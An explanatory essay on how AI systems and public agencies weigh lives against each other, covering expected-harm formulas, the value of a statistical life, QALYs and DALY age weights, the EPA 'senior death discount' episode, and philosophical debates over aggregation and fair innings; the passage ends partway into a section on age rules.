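# Should AI systems encode explicit tradeoff weights between people's lives?

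## What it means for a machine to weigh one life against another

A weight between lives is a number or rule that makes harm to one person count for more or less than the same harm to another. Governments and hospitals have argued over such weights for decades, mostly when valuing safety rules or rationing medical care. Software now makes some of these comparisons. Formulas rank patients waiting for a donated organ, driverless cars compare paths that expose different people to danger, and language models answer questions in which one group's survival competes with another's. Whoever builds such a system must decide whether every death counts as equally bad (equal weighting) or whether a personal characteristic such as age, sex, disability or nationality changes how much a death counts. The law sometimes limits this choice, as German law does by protecting human dignity.

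### The formula

Most of these decisions fit one formula. For each available action, the system multiplies three numbers for every person the action affects and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the lowest total.

cost of an action = sum over all people of (weight × probability of harm × severity of harm)

The last two terms are ordinary risk analysis. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2016) reprints a table from a Google patent that uses both. A driverless car is stuck behind a truck and could edge into the left lane for a better view of the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. A collision from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, which gives a penalty of 3. Losing the camera's current view carries a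 penalty of 1, the same as the risk to the pedestrian. The magnitudes are illustrative, and Google may never have used them. The table has a single row for all pedestrians, so it weights them equally.

Any of the three terms can introduce inequality. The simplest way is to assign people different weights, such as 2 for a child and 1 for an adult.

A tradeoff weight can also enter through the unit used to measure severity. A system that counts deaths scores each one as 1. If it counts life-years instead, it scores a death by the years the person would otherwise have lived, and if it counts quality-adjusted life-years, it also gives less weight to years in ill health. Regulators and health economists have standard measures for this.

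- The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money a population gives up for small cuts in death risk, expressed per death avoided. In the example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010), 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, so the VSL is $5 million. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.
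- A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is death; states that the public rates as worse than death score below 0. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of a patient called Helen, who without treatment would live three years at a score of 0.61 (1.83 QALYs) and with it five years at 0.97 (4.85 QALYs), a gain of 3.02.
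- A disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) measures loss, so a health service wants fewer of them. The definition in the WHO's *Global burden of disease* adds the years that people lose to early death to the years they lose by living in less than full health.

Probability is the least obvious way for a machine to favour some people over others, because it can do so even when every life has equal weight. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the software minimises expected deaths, it will always hit the rider with the helmet, who is likelier to survive. Age has a similar effect. By the figures Goodall cites, a 70-year-old car passenger is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that had to strike one of two otherwise identical vehicles would therefore steer towards the one carrying the younger passenger. In medicine the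 same arithmetic tends to favour the young. Suppose an operation succeeds nine times in ten at 30 and six times in ten at 75. A rule that maximises expected survivors gives the only available slot to the younger patient, even without an explicit preference for youth.

### One person aged 30 or two aged 75

Suppose a rescuer, human or machine, can save either one 30-year-old with 50 years left to live or two 75-year-olds with 12 years left each. Either rescue is certain to work, and anyone not rescued will die.

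| Rule | One aged 30 | Two aged 75 | Who lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count deaths avoided | 1 | 2 | The two |
| Count life-years | 50 | 24 | The one |
| Count life-years, discounted at 3% a year | 25.7 | 19.9 | The one |
| Count life-years, discounted at 7% a year | 13.8 | 15.9 | The two |
| Count QALYs, if the 30-year-old's health score is 0.4 and the others' is 1 | 20 | 24 | The two |
| Toss a coin | 50% chance | 50% chance | Either |

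Discounting gives a benefit less weight the further in the future it occurs. In its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to discount at both 3% and 7% when a rule's costs and benefits occur at different times. In this example, switching from one rate to the other changes who is rescued. The choice also changes in the QALY row, where the 30-year-old dies because poor health lowers the value assigned to their remaining years.

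The plain life-year rule also implies an exchange rate between lives. If a 30-year-old has 50 years left and a 75-year-old has 12, the rule treats one 30-year-old as equal to a little over four 75-year-olds. It would save the 30-year-old over four 75-year-olds, but not over five. A rule that counted deaths, with a weight of 50/12 for the 30-year-old and 1 for each 75-year-old, would make the same choices. An engineer can therefore replace unequal weights on deaths with equal weights on life-years without changing any outcome.

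If the engineer deletes age from the inputs to avoid weighing lives, the system still follows a rule. It gives every person a weight of 1, counts deaths, and saves the two. People have serious arguments against this rule. Believers in fair innings, who hold that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, would put the 30-year-old first. Another engineer could refuse to weight people and count every life-year equally, and that system would also save the 30-year-old. Flipping a coin is a rule too, so "we do not weigh lives" cannot fully describe a system that has to save someone. These rules need not be equally good, and equal weighting has the practical advantage that it requires very little information about anyone.

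### Explicit and implicit weights

An explicit weight is one that someone wrote down and that others can read and contest. For example, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, multiplies the QALYs a treatment gains by 1.2 for moderately severe illnesses and 1.7 for highly severe ones. Helen's 3.02 QALYs would become 5.13 if her condition were classed as highly severe.

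In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission published guidance that set the value of a statistical life (VSL) for people under 18 at twice the adult figure in sensitivity analyses, which check how far a result depends on its assumptions. Because the guidance gave an explicit figure, critics could challenge it directly. They objected that the evidence came from a few surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. The Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and repeated both objections in its Federal Register notice (2026).

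An implicit weight is one that nobody wrote down, so an observer has to infer it from the choices a system or institution makes. Goodall describes a second patent, in which a driverless car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, this shifts some risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. The software doesn't explicitly rank the two groups, but someone could infer a ranking once enough crashes had been recorded.

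### Statistical and identified people

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified and statistical lives. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, the post office will be swamped with small change to save her. But if hospitals will decline without a sales tax, and a few more patients will die as a result, hardly anyone will donate. Those patients are statistical lives because their deaths are predictable, but nobody can say who they will be when the decision is made.

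Despite the fame of the example, it is uncertain how strongly people favour an identified person over an unidentified one. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) reran a well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from the same year. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki (2018) addresses the separate question of whether people *ought* to favour the identified. He imagines five women in danger, two of whom will die if nobody acts: Alice and one of the other four. A rescuer can save either Alice or the unknown other. Żuradzki examines the main arguments for preferring Alice, including arguments from fair chances and from what one could justify to each person, and finds none convincing.

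The distinction matters here because the VSL applies only to statistical lives. Circular A-4 restricts the figure to small changes in risk and rules out applying it to an identifiable individual. Goodall points out that a VSL of $9.4 million, the official transport figure at the time, does not let anyone pay that sum and then legally kill somebody. He suggests that the value of a life in a car's calculations should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. The boundary is hard to apply to software because a programmer may write a rule years before the crash in which it operates. Everyone the rule will affect is statistical when it is written, but by the time of the crash there is a particular person in front of the car.

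### Whether losses to different people add up

The formula makes sense only if losses to different people can be added together, which the philosopher John Taurek denied in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose you own a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same for fifty against one. If David is told that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose a life, as would David, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as large. Numbers matter with objects because five paintings are worth more to their owner than one, but Taurek's concern for people starts from what each of them stands to lose.

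Derek Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) is the best-known reply. Everyone understands that fifty headaches in one life can involve more suffering than a single migraine, and Parfit sees no reason why "more" should stop making sense when the headaches belong to fifty people. He also argues that saving the larger group does not slight the person left behind: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Parfit allows that tossing a coin has something in its favour, since it gives David a chance, but thinks the extra lives outweigh this.

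A later paper, *Save the Five*, tries to persuade Taurek's followers from a premise they already accept, that we should raise a person's chance of survival when doing so affects nobody else. Six people are on two islands, five on the larger and one on the smaller. A die has settled who is where, but nobody yet knows the result. Each person has a five-in-six chance of living if the rescue ship goes to the larger island and a one-in-six chance if it goes to the smaller. Anyone who considered the six people one at a time would pick the better odds for each, which means sending the ship to the five. Taurek had come close to granting this, writing that people who share a rescue service might well agree in advance to save the greatest number, because none of them knows which group they will be in.

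That concession applies to much of what software does, because its rules are written before anyone knows who they will affect. It applies much less to unequal weights. I may not know whether I will be among the few or the many, but a 75-year-old already knows that a life-year rule counts against them, and a disabled person knows the same about a QALY rule.

The other classic objection, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that adding up benefits across people ignores the separateness of persons. It can make sense for someone to accept a painful hour at the dentist in exchange for painless years, because the same person gets the years. If the 30-year-old dies so that the two others live, the 30-year-old gets nothing in return. Defenders of adding up reply that the same is true of the two if the rescuer saves the 30-year-old instead, and that a loss can be outweighed and still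 be a loss to somebody. *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (2013) considers several readings of Rawls's phrase and concludes that none gives grounds for rejecting sums across people. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't avoid the objection if *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* is right that such weights fail to respect the distinction between persons in ways strikingly similar to simple adding up.

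The replies seem good enough to keep the formula in use, at least for rules set in advance, but they don't settle what it should count. Parfit's "each counts for one" sounds like an argument for counting lives. A defender of life-years can answer that each *year* counts for one, and the debate with Taurek doesn't show which view is right.

### Three kinds of system

An allocation score is a formula that ranks patients for a scarce treatment, such as a donated liver. The patients are identified people with medical records. Many of the formula's weights are explicit because it is written down, but its choice of unit and its survival estimates can still favour some groups in ways the written terms do not show.

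A trajectory planner is the software in a driverless car that compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. It comes closest to applying the formula literally, but it works from uncertain readings. In Goodall's illustration, the car estimates a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead and a 70% probability that she will run into the road. It may have no information about her age, and part of the dispute is whether its designers should try to provide it.

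Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from large collections of writing. Their developers don't have to specify what different lives are worth, so any weights the models have may be implicit. Researchers look for these weights with forced choices, questions that make the model pick one of two outcomes and don't let it treat them as equal. They then calculate the exchange rates between lives that would best explain the answers.

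## The American "senior death discount" and the single value of a statistical life

Economists also infer the VSL from choices, mostly from the jobs people take. Suppose two warehouses offer the same work for the same hours, but one pays $1,200 a year more and has one extra death per 10,000 workers each year. If 10,000 people take the more dangerous job, together they earn an extra $12 million a year and one more of them dies, so their VSL is $12 million.

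VSL = extra pay per year ÷ extra risk of death per year = $1,200 ÷ 0.0001 = $12 million

Real jobs differ in more than danger, so researchers use wage data from thousands of workers to estimate how pay rises with the death rate, holding education, experience and the job's other features constant. The estimate is too high if they miss something unpleasant that goes along with danger, such as dirt, noise or minor injuries. It may be too low for the general public if people who take dangerous jobs mind danger less than most.

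The main alternative is to ask people in surveys what they would pay for a slightly lower risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Technical Addendum* (2002), a study of a clean-air bill, averaged 26 estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys, and got $6.1 million in 1999 dollars. The five survey estimates alone averaged $3.7 million. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) puts the average at $12.0 million in 2022 dollars, using wage studies and correcting for bias in which results get published.

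The wage data include few very young or very old people. Air pollution mostly kills people over 65, so an agency that puts a dollar value on cleaner air has to decide whether a figure estimated from workers applies to retirees.

### The Clear Skies analysis

In February 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Initiative, which would have cut power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70%. EPA's base estimate valued each death avoided at $6.1 million, regardless of age, and put the plan's health benefits in 2020 at $93.0 billion. Its alternative estimate used $3.7 million for most people and $2.3 million for those over 70 (65 in the agency's tables), and put the benefits at $11.2 billion. Both figures exceeded the plan's 2020 cost of $6.5 billion, but the alternative estimate would have made a stricter plan much harder to justify.

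Most of the $82 billion gap had causes other than the age factor. In the alternative estimate, the agency counted only deaths that follow within days or weeks of exposure, which cut the number avoided in 2020 from 11,900 to 7,200. It dropped the wage studies and kept the surveys, which lowered the VSL by about 40% before any adjustment for age. It also assumed that each person killed by pollution lost five years of life, or six months if the cause was chronic lung disease, and valued only that lost time. Finally, it valued chronic bronchitis at the cost of treatment instead of what people would pay to avoid it.

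According to the agency's tables, avoided deaths among people aged 65 and over were worth about $7.9 billion in 2020 in the alternative estimate. Dividing by 0.63 to undo the age factor gives $12.6 billion, so the factor removed about $4.7 billion, or 6% of the gap. Its effect was small because the other changes had already reduced the sum it applied to. When the agency applied age adjustments from the same source to the base estimate and changed nothing else, benefits fell by $40 billion. The Congressional Research Service later put the effect at more than $13 billion a year, which matches neither figure.

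### Where the 37% came from, and how it went

The factor goes back to a 1982 survey in which the economist Michael Jones-Lee asked people in Britain what they would pay for safer roads. In results he published in 1989, a 70-year-old would pay 63% of what a 40-year-old would for the same cut in risk. In a later survey of his, the figure was 92%. EPA reported both figures and used 63%, saying it would show the largest effect age could have.

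That was a thin basis for a national figure. Jones-Lee told the *Miami Herald*, "I certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure." Kniesner and Viscusi point out that British incomes, pensions and health insurance all differ from American ones. In 2002, researchers at the think tank Resources for the Future looked for the same pattern among Americans and found no meaningful difference by age, according to *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003), a critical account by the campaign group Center for Effective Government.

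Environmental groups named the factor the "senior death discount". In April 2003 EPA officials came to the University of California, Los Angeles, to ask older people how the agency could protect them better. Protesters met the officials with stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. In *Value of life for senior citizens*, Crawford (2003), an 80-year-old from Dallas, told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that the discount was "wrong, wrong, wrong".

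Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defended the discount with the example of a fire chief who has one pump and two fires, and can save either 11 people in a nursing home or 10 toddlers in a nursery. They thought the chief should obviously choose the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would have enough pumps for both. That reply overlooks the fact that safety budgets do run out, but the example still fits Clear Skies badly, because cleaner air would have protected old and young together. The discount reduced the amount the government could justify spending on older people's safety, and nothing in the plan redirected the savings to children.

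Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, withdrew the factor on 7 May 2003. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003) includes a letter in which Senator Joe Lieberman complained that John Graham was still calling the overall approach valid a day after her announcement. Graham ran the White House office that reviews regulations and had promoted the approach. On 30 May he sent agencies a memo telling them to stop using the factor and to give people of all ages the same VSL. Congress then barred agencies from spending money in the 2004 budget year on analyses with age-adjustment factors.

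The gap between the two estimates remained. EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2003), published that September, put the total benefits of a revised bill in 2020 at $113 billion by the base method and $23 billion by the alternative.

In the same month, the OMB issued Circular A-4, which told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age. It also recommended that they consider a second set of results in life-years, with a larger value per year for senior citizens because they face more health risks overall and may have savings to spend on safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that the OMB did not specify how much larger the value should be or who counts as a senior citizen.

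### How life-years bring the discount back

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the VSL spread over the discounted years a person is expected to live. The calculation is the one a bank uses to turn a loan into equal yearly payments:

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here r is the discount rate and L is the number of years left. For a person with 40 years left, a VSL of $12 million and a discount rate of 3% give a numerator of $360,000 and a denominator of 1 − 1.03^−40, or about 0.693. Each year is therefore worth about $519,000.

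At the same yearly value, someone with 10 years left is worth about $4.4 million, the sum of ten yearly amounts of $519,000 discounted at 3%. That is 63% less than the $12 million for the person with 40 years left, a much deeper cut than the 37% that caused the protests. Although the analyst has written no age factor, using a year of life as the unit has the same effect as an unequal weight, as it did with the 30-year-old and the two 75-year-olds.

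A larger VSLY for older people reduces the effect, but removing it takes a large increase. To value the person with 10 years left at $12 million, an agency would need a VSLY of about $1.4 million, 2.7 times the figure for the younger person. The Center for Effective Government objected in 2003 that a correction of that size would make it pointless to count life-years. The objection seems right when people lose their whole remaining lives, but life-years are still useful when a policy adds a few months.

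In the Clear Skies estimate that made the senior discount notorious, the same arithmetic gave most older people's deaths a value about 60% higher than younger people's. EPA spread $3.7 million over 35 years for younger people, or about $172,000 a year, and $2.3 million over only 10 years for older people, or about $273,000 a year. It then assumed that most victims lose five years of life at any age. Five discounted years came to $0.79 million for a younger person and $1.25 million for an older one. After adjusting for rising incomes, EPA valued most deaths in 2020 at $1.0 million for people under 65 and $1.6 million for people over 65.

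Graham cited the two yearly values to the Los Angeles Times as evidence that the government considered older people's life-years precious. His defence was accurate but incomplete. The age factor still reduced the value of each older person's death by 37%, and the assumption that victims had little time left to live reduced the value of every death, most of which were older people's.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later held Graham's job, argued for using life-years in 2004. Since everyone dies eventually, no policy saves a life for good, and "life-extension is always what is at issue". He thought a rule that gives 25 people a total of 500 more years was plainly better than one that gives 25 people a total of 50. But in 2007 the EPA's scientific advisers told the agency that a constant VSLY was unwarranted, and that the evidence was too weak for a VSL that varies with age.

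Sunstein and the advisers were partly answering different questions. Sunstein's example is persuasive if a constant VSLY is a claim about how much good a policy does. But a constant VSLY is a poor description of what people will pay. In the wage data that Kniesner and Viscusi use, the VSLY rises to $686,000 at age 54 and is higher at 62 than at 39. An agency can decide to count every year of life equally, but it can't present that decision as a finding from labour market data.

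The discount has also returned in practice. In its 2023 estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases, the EPA divided its standard VSL by the undiscounted remaining life expectancy of a person of about 40, which gave about $326,000 a year. It then multiplied this by the years remaining at each age. Other governments have been more open about it. Resources for the Future's *Valuing Reductions in Mortality Risk* records that in 2000 Canada used a VSL 25% lower for people over 65, and that in 2001 the European Commission recommended a VSL that declines with age.

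### One value for every age

Kniesner and Viscusi compare the EPA's climate method with the values implied by workers' choices. Wage studies put the VSL at $6.1 million at age 18, $14.3 million at its peak at 46, and $9.4 million at 62. The table compares their estimates at other ages with the climate method and a single value, in millions of 2022 dollars.

| Age | Wage evidence | Years of life left | Single value |
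|---|---|---|---|
| At birth | None | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| 20 | About 6 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 60 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| 80 | None | 2.8 | 12.6 |

The life-year values and the wage-based values don't support each other. At age 20, the life-year method gives three times the wage-based figure, and by age 60 it gives about two-thirds of it. It also counts one newborn's death as equal to almost nine deaths at age 80.

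Kniesner and Viscusi nevertheless want agencies to use one value for everyone in most cases. Under this principle, which they call equitable risk trade-offs, the government should be willing to spend the same amount to remove the same risk, whoever faces it. They also distrust the alternatives. The wage curve covers only ages 18 to 62, and extending it below 18 would soon value small children at close to nothing. The curve rises and falls much as earnings do over a lifetime, so the low figure at 18 probably reflects how much money 18-year-olds have more than how much they want to live.

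On their own figures, a single value overstates what the youngest and oldest workers would pay and understates what people between about 30 and 60 would pay. The agency is therefore choosing equal weighting rather than deriving it from the market. That doesn't seem to me an objection to equal weighting, since a weight based on spending power would need a moral defence too.

Their main exception is harder to limit. They accept the use of life-years when a policy extends life only briefly, as with a new drug for patients about to die. In 2002 the EPA treated pollution deaths in much the same way, assuming that victims had five years or six months left. If that assumption had been sound, a supporter of the single value might have had to accept much of the lower estimate. But the agency itself doubted that five years fitted everyone, because some of the deaths were probably heart attacks in people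 not already close to death, and about a fifth of the victims outside the lung-disease group were under 65.

Children raise the opposite question, whether some people should count for *more*. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the VSL for people under 18, to $23.2 million, compared with $11.6 million for an adult. It withdrew the resulting guidance in 2026. The proposal arose from a rule on window-blind cords, which can strangle small children. Even with the doubled value, the rule's benefits fell short of its costs; the Commission would have had to triple the value. It issued the rule anyway, since the law did not require the rule to pass a cost-benefit test, and a federal appeals court overturned the rule in 2023.

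The surveys behind the doubling give mixed results. In an American survey about sunscreen and skin cancer, parents valued a child's life at twice their own. In Italy and the Czech Republic, researchers found premiums of 40% and 60% for children in road deaths but none in cancer deaths. In a French survey, parents valued risks to their child at 2.6 times the risk to themselves, and risks to other adults in the household at 2.5 times. On that evidence, parents value everyone else in the household above themselves and give children no special premium over other adults. Kniesner and Viscusi conclude that the studies don't justify a higher value for children.

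Weights are relative, so raising one group's weight lowers everyone else's by comparison. Doubling the value of a child's life makes an adult's death count half as much as a child's. Under the 2002 factor, before the agency converted lives into years, an older person's death counted for 63% of a younger person's. The proposal for children was therefore more unequal, even though it raised one group's value without lowering any other group's.

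### Income

Agencies don't use a lower VSL for poor people, although a measure of what people will pay should be lower for those with less money. The EPA's economic advisers told it to raise the VSL as the country grows richer but not to distinguish between richer and poorer people at any one time, partly "because of the sensitivity of making such distinctions" and partly because the evidence was too limited. The EPA therefore multiplied its VSL by 1.278 to account for expected income growth by 2020 and used the same figure for every income group. In the same analysis, it valued lost working days by local wages, so a sick day was worth less in a poor county than in a rich one, even though a death was worth the same in both.

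A reasonable argument for varying the VSL is that when people pay for their own protection through higher prices or lower wages, a uniform figure can make poor households buy more safety than they want, with money they would rather spend on rent or food. The argument is weaker when someone else bears most of the cost. A lower VSL for a poor district beside a power station, for example, mainly helps the station's owners. Senator Barbara Boxer's 2008 bill would have forbidden the EPA to lower the VSL because of age, income, race, illness, disability or any other personal attribute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill cleared a committee, but the full Senate never voted on it.

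In 2023 the OMB tried to deal with income through the whole cost-benefit sum. Its revised Circular A-4 let agencies apply distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer group:

weight = (the group's median income ÷ the national median income)^−1.4

A dollar to a group with half the national median income counts as about $2.60, and a dollar to a group with twice the median counts as about 38 cents. The reasoning is that an extra dollar does more for someone who has less money.

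These weights are hard to combine with a single VSL. The national VSL already values a poor person's safety at more than they would pay for it. If an agency then multiplied that VSL by 2.6, a death in the poorer group would count for 2.6 times a death at the national median. To avoid this, the agency would have to leave deaths out of the weighting or start from a lower VSL for the poor, which agencies have avoided publishing. Old people received less attention in the new Circular than the poor did. Kniesner and Viscusi count one mention of the elderly in it and 14 of children.

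President Trump rescinded the 2023 Circular, including its weights, in January 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. Viscusi (2025), who had argued against the weights as a reviewer of the draft, has since discussed how a future administration might revise the Circular again.

### When the agency removes the number

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone. It made the change in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, arguing that its earlier figures were more precise than the science could support. It promised to keep estimating emissions and to return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in its models. It told critics that it could consider health effects without pricing them.

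Critics argue that the costs to industry are still counted in full. A reader who compares the totals will see a precise cost beside a benefit that is missing its largest part. *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003), from the Office of Management and Budget, reviewed 107 major federal rules from the previous ten years and put their yearly benefits at $146 billion to $230 billion. Four EPA rules on air pollution accounted for $101 billion to $119 billion of that.

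In the base estimate for Clear Skies in 2020, avoided deaths made up $88.9 billion of the $96.0 billion in total benefits. Without them, the benefits would have been about $7 billion, slightly more than the $6.5 billion cost. For 2010, they would have been about $3 billion, less than the $3.7 billion cost. If the agency had also left out the illnesses that particles and ozone cause, the benefits for 2020 would have been about $3 billion, nearly all from clearer views in national parks and wilderness areas.

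EPA acknowledged in 2002 that the number of deaths avoided in 2020 could be as high as 35,000 if it relied on a different study, or as low as 2,200 if particles did no harm below the level of a proposed air-quality standard. Such wide uncertainty is a reason to publish a range. Avoiding even 2,200 deaths, at the $7.44 million the agency used for each, would have been worth about $16 billion, well over twice the plan's cost that year.

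An agency that removes the number still weighs lives against costs, but the weight is now implicit. If it turns down a $100 million rule whose only effect would have been to prevent 20 deaths, it has treated each death as worth less than $5 million. Anyone who relies on the printed total alone has treated each death as worth nothing, which is a discount of 100%, compared with the 37% that protesters objected to in 2003. The 100% discount applies to people of every age, but in practice it falls mostly on the old, since people over 65 made up about three-quarters of the deaths that Clear Skies would have prevented.

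The 2003 Circular, which is in force again, contains a partial remedy. When an important benefit has no dollar value, the OMB tells agencies to run a break-even analysis to work out how large that benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost. The $100 million rule would have to prevent 20 deaths if each is valued at $5 million, or 10 at $10 million. An agency can do this without claiming to know exactly how many people a pollutant kills, but if it rejected the rule, it would have to show the public the dollar value per life behind that decision.

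## Age weights in health economics and the fair innings argument

The EPA gave up its age factor after little more than a year. A steeper one ran through the Global Burden of Disease study, the main international tally of death and illness, from the 1990s until the study's 2010 round. The study measures losses in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), and its designers gave each year of life a weight that depended on the age at which a person lives it:

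weight = 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age)

The age weight rises from zero at birth to a peak at 25, then falls slowly. A year of life counts for about 0.68 at age 5, 1.52 at 25 and 0.71 at 70, so a year at 70 counts for about 46% as much as a year at 25. Every year between roughly 9 and 55 counts for more than 1.

The constant 0.1658 only sets the scale. According to *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time*, the designers chose it so that the global DALY total for 1990 would be the same with or without age weights. The relative weights of different ages depend on the constant 0.04.

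### Why a year at 25 counted for more

In *Quantifying the burden of disease* (1994), the physician and economist Christopher Murray, who helped to devise the DALY, explained that 30-year-olds' years get extra weight because children and old people depend on adults. When a parent of 30 falls ill, the children and perhaps an ageing grandparent lose support as well. The argument does not imply that 30-year-olds enjoy life more or deserve it more.

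If that is the reason, age is a crude way to apply it. The formula gives 1.52 to a 25-year-old with no dependants and 0.71 to a 70-year-old raising two grandchildren. In *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)*, Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015) record that critics asked why the designers didn't also weight people by occupation, which few supporters of age weights would want to do.

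Anand and Hanson's *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997) rejects both the age weights and the discounting of future years. It also argues that the DALY's supporters confuse two tasks, measuring ill health and deciding where to spend money, which require different information. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Murray's curve. A year with a broken hip is no shorter or less painful at 70 than at 25, so a statistic that gives it half the weight at 70 is not measuring health, even if a health ministry might have some reason to treat parents of young children first.

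The weights affected deaths in a more complicated way than illness. A year at age 5 had a low weight, but a child who died at 5 also lost the heavily weighted years that would have followed. The table shows how many DALYs a death at 5, 30 or 75 added, assuming the first two people would have lived to 80 and the third to 87.

| Age at death | Years lost, unweighted | With age weights | With age weights and a 3% discount |
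|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 84.1 | 36.4 |
| 30 | 50 | 50.9 | 29.6 |
| 75 | 12 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

With age weights alone, one 30-year-old counts as much as about eight 75-year-olds instead of four. Adding discounting lowers that to about five and a half, because many of the years the 30-year-old loses are far in the future. The original study used both age weights and discounting.

### What the 2010 round removed

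Support for the weights had been declining for years. According to Chen and colleagues, the study published its results for 2000 both with and without them, and the major European studies of the early 2000s left them out. The 2010 round dropped age weights and discounting together, apparently in response to critics such as Anand and Hanson. Chen and colleagues describe both practices as difficult to calculate and sometimes difficult to justify.

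The study switched from the values in the table's last column to those in the first. The weight of a death more than doubled at ages 5 and 75 but rose by about 70% at age 30, so small children and old people gained relative to adults in mid-life. A year with the same illness now counts equally at every age.

The 2010 study also removed a difference between the sexes by using a life expectancy at birth of 86 years for both. The early studies had assumed 82.5 years for women and 80 for men, so before any weighting, a baby girl's death counted as 2.5 more years of life lost than a baby boy's.

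Like any count of life-years, the study still treats one death at 30 as equal to about four at 75.

### Fair innings

Murray's weights depend on what people do for others, whereas the health economist Alan Williams considered how much healthy life each person has already had. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), Williams describes the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as "three score years and ten". On this view, those who die sooner have been cheated, and those who live longer are on borrowed time. The fair innings argument is about a person's health over their whole life rather than their current illness, and it rests on a dislike of inequality. Williams treated age at death as only a first approximation, because someone who reaches 70 after decades of illness may not have had a fair innings.

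The fair innings argument goes further than counting life-years. Suppose a treatment could give either a 30-year-old or a 75-year-old two more healthy years, after which the patient would die. A rule that counts life-years or QALYs scores the two options equally. Fair innings favours the 30-year-old, who would otherwise die 40 years short of the normal span. Williams accepted that this means more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would require. *One and done* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly" and his warning that anyone who gives priority to one group must be willing to name the group that loses it.

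During the COVID-19 pandemic, a few of the bodies that wrote rules for rationing intensive care adopted the fair innings argument. *Systemising triage* found it in guidelines from Australia and New Zealand, where it served as a tie-breaker between patients with similar clinical priority. Canada's medical association suggested something similar, and Pakistan's bioethics committee set out five age bands. Belgium's advisory committee rejected fair innings, as did Spain's health ministry, which thought it violated equal human dignity.

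The philosopher John Harris stated the case for fair innings in *The Value of Life* (1985) before arguing against the use of age. Harris wrote that it is always a misfortune to die when you want to go on living, but that only people who die early also suffer a tragedy. Against the use of age, he argued that a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old who both want to live would lose the same thing by dying, the rest of their life, and that neither knows how long that would be. He considers it ageist to rank them by date of birth because doing so treats one person's wish to live as worth less than the other's.

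Harris's argument is strong when nobody can tell how long either patient would live, but it gets harder to accept as the prognosis becomes clearer. If doctors are confident that one patient has a month left and the other has decades, the two still have equal claims under Harris's premise, and many people who dislike age limits would reject that. His objection also applies to a rule that counts life-years, because that rule ranks the two patients in the same order as fair innings does.

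Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, tried to avoid setting the young against the old. In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) and later in *Just Health*, he asks how a prudent person who didn't know their own age would spread a fixed allowance of health care over a whole life. If one allocation let everybody live to 75, and another let half the population live to 100 while the other half died at 50, the average lifespan would be 75 in both cases, but a cautious person would probably choose the certain 75. On this view, a rule that favours the young means that people give up some care in their eighties to improve their chances of reaching that age.

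Much depends on what counts as prudent. Someone who longs to meet their great-grandchildren might reasonably gamble on living to 100. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health*, examines whether anyone can settle the budget without first deciding what makes a life good.

### Does one age rule for everybody count as equal treatment?

People who defend age rules often point out that everyone ages, so ranking patients by age gives each person high priority early in life and low priority late. Ranking them by race, in contrast, disadvantages some people for their whole lives. *Systemising triage* uses this argument to answer the charge that age rules discriminate.

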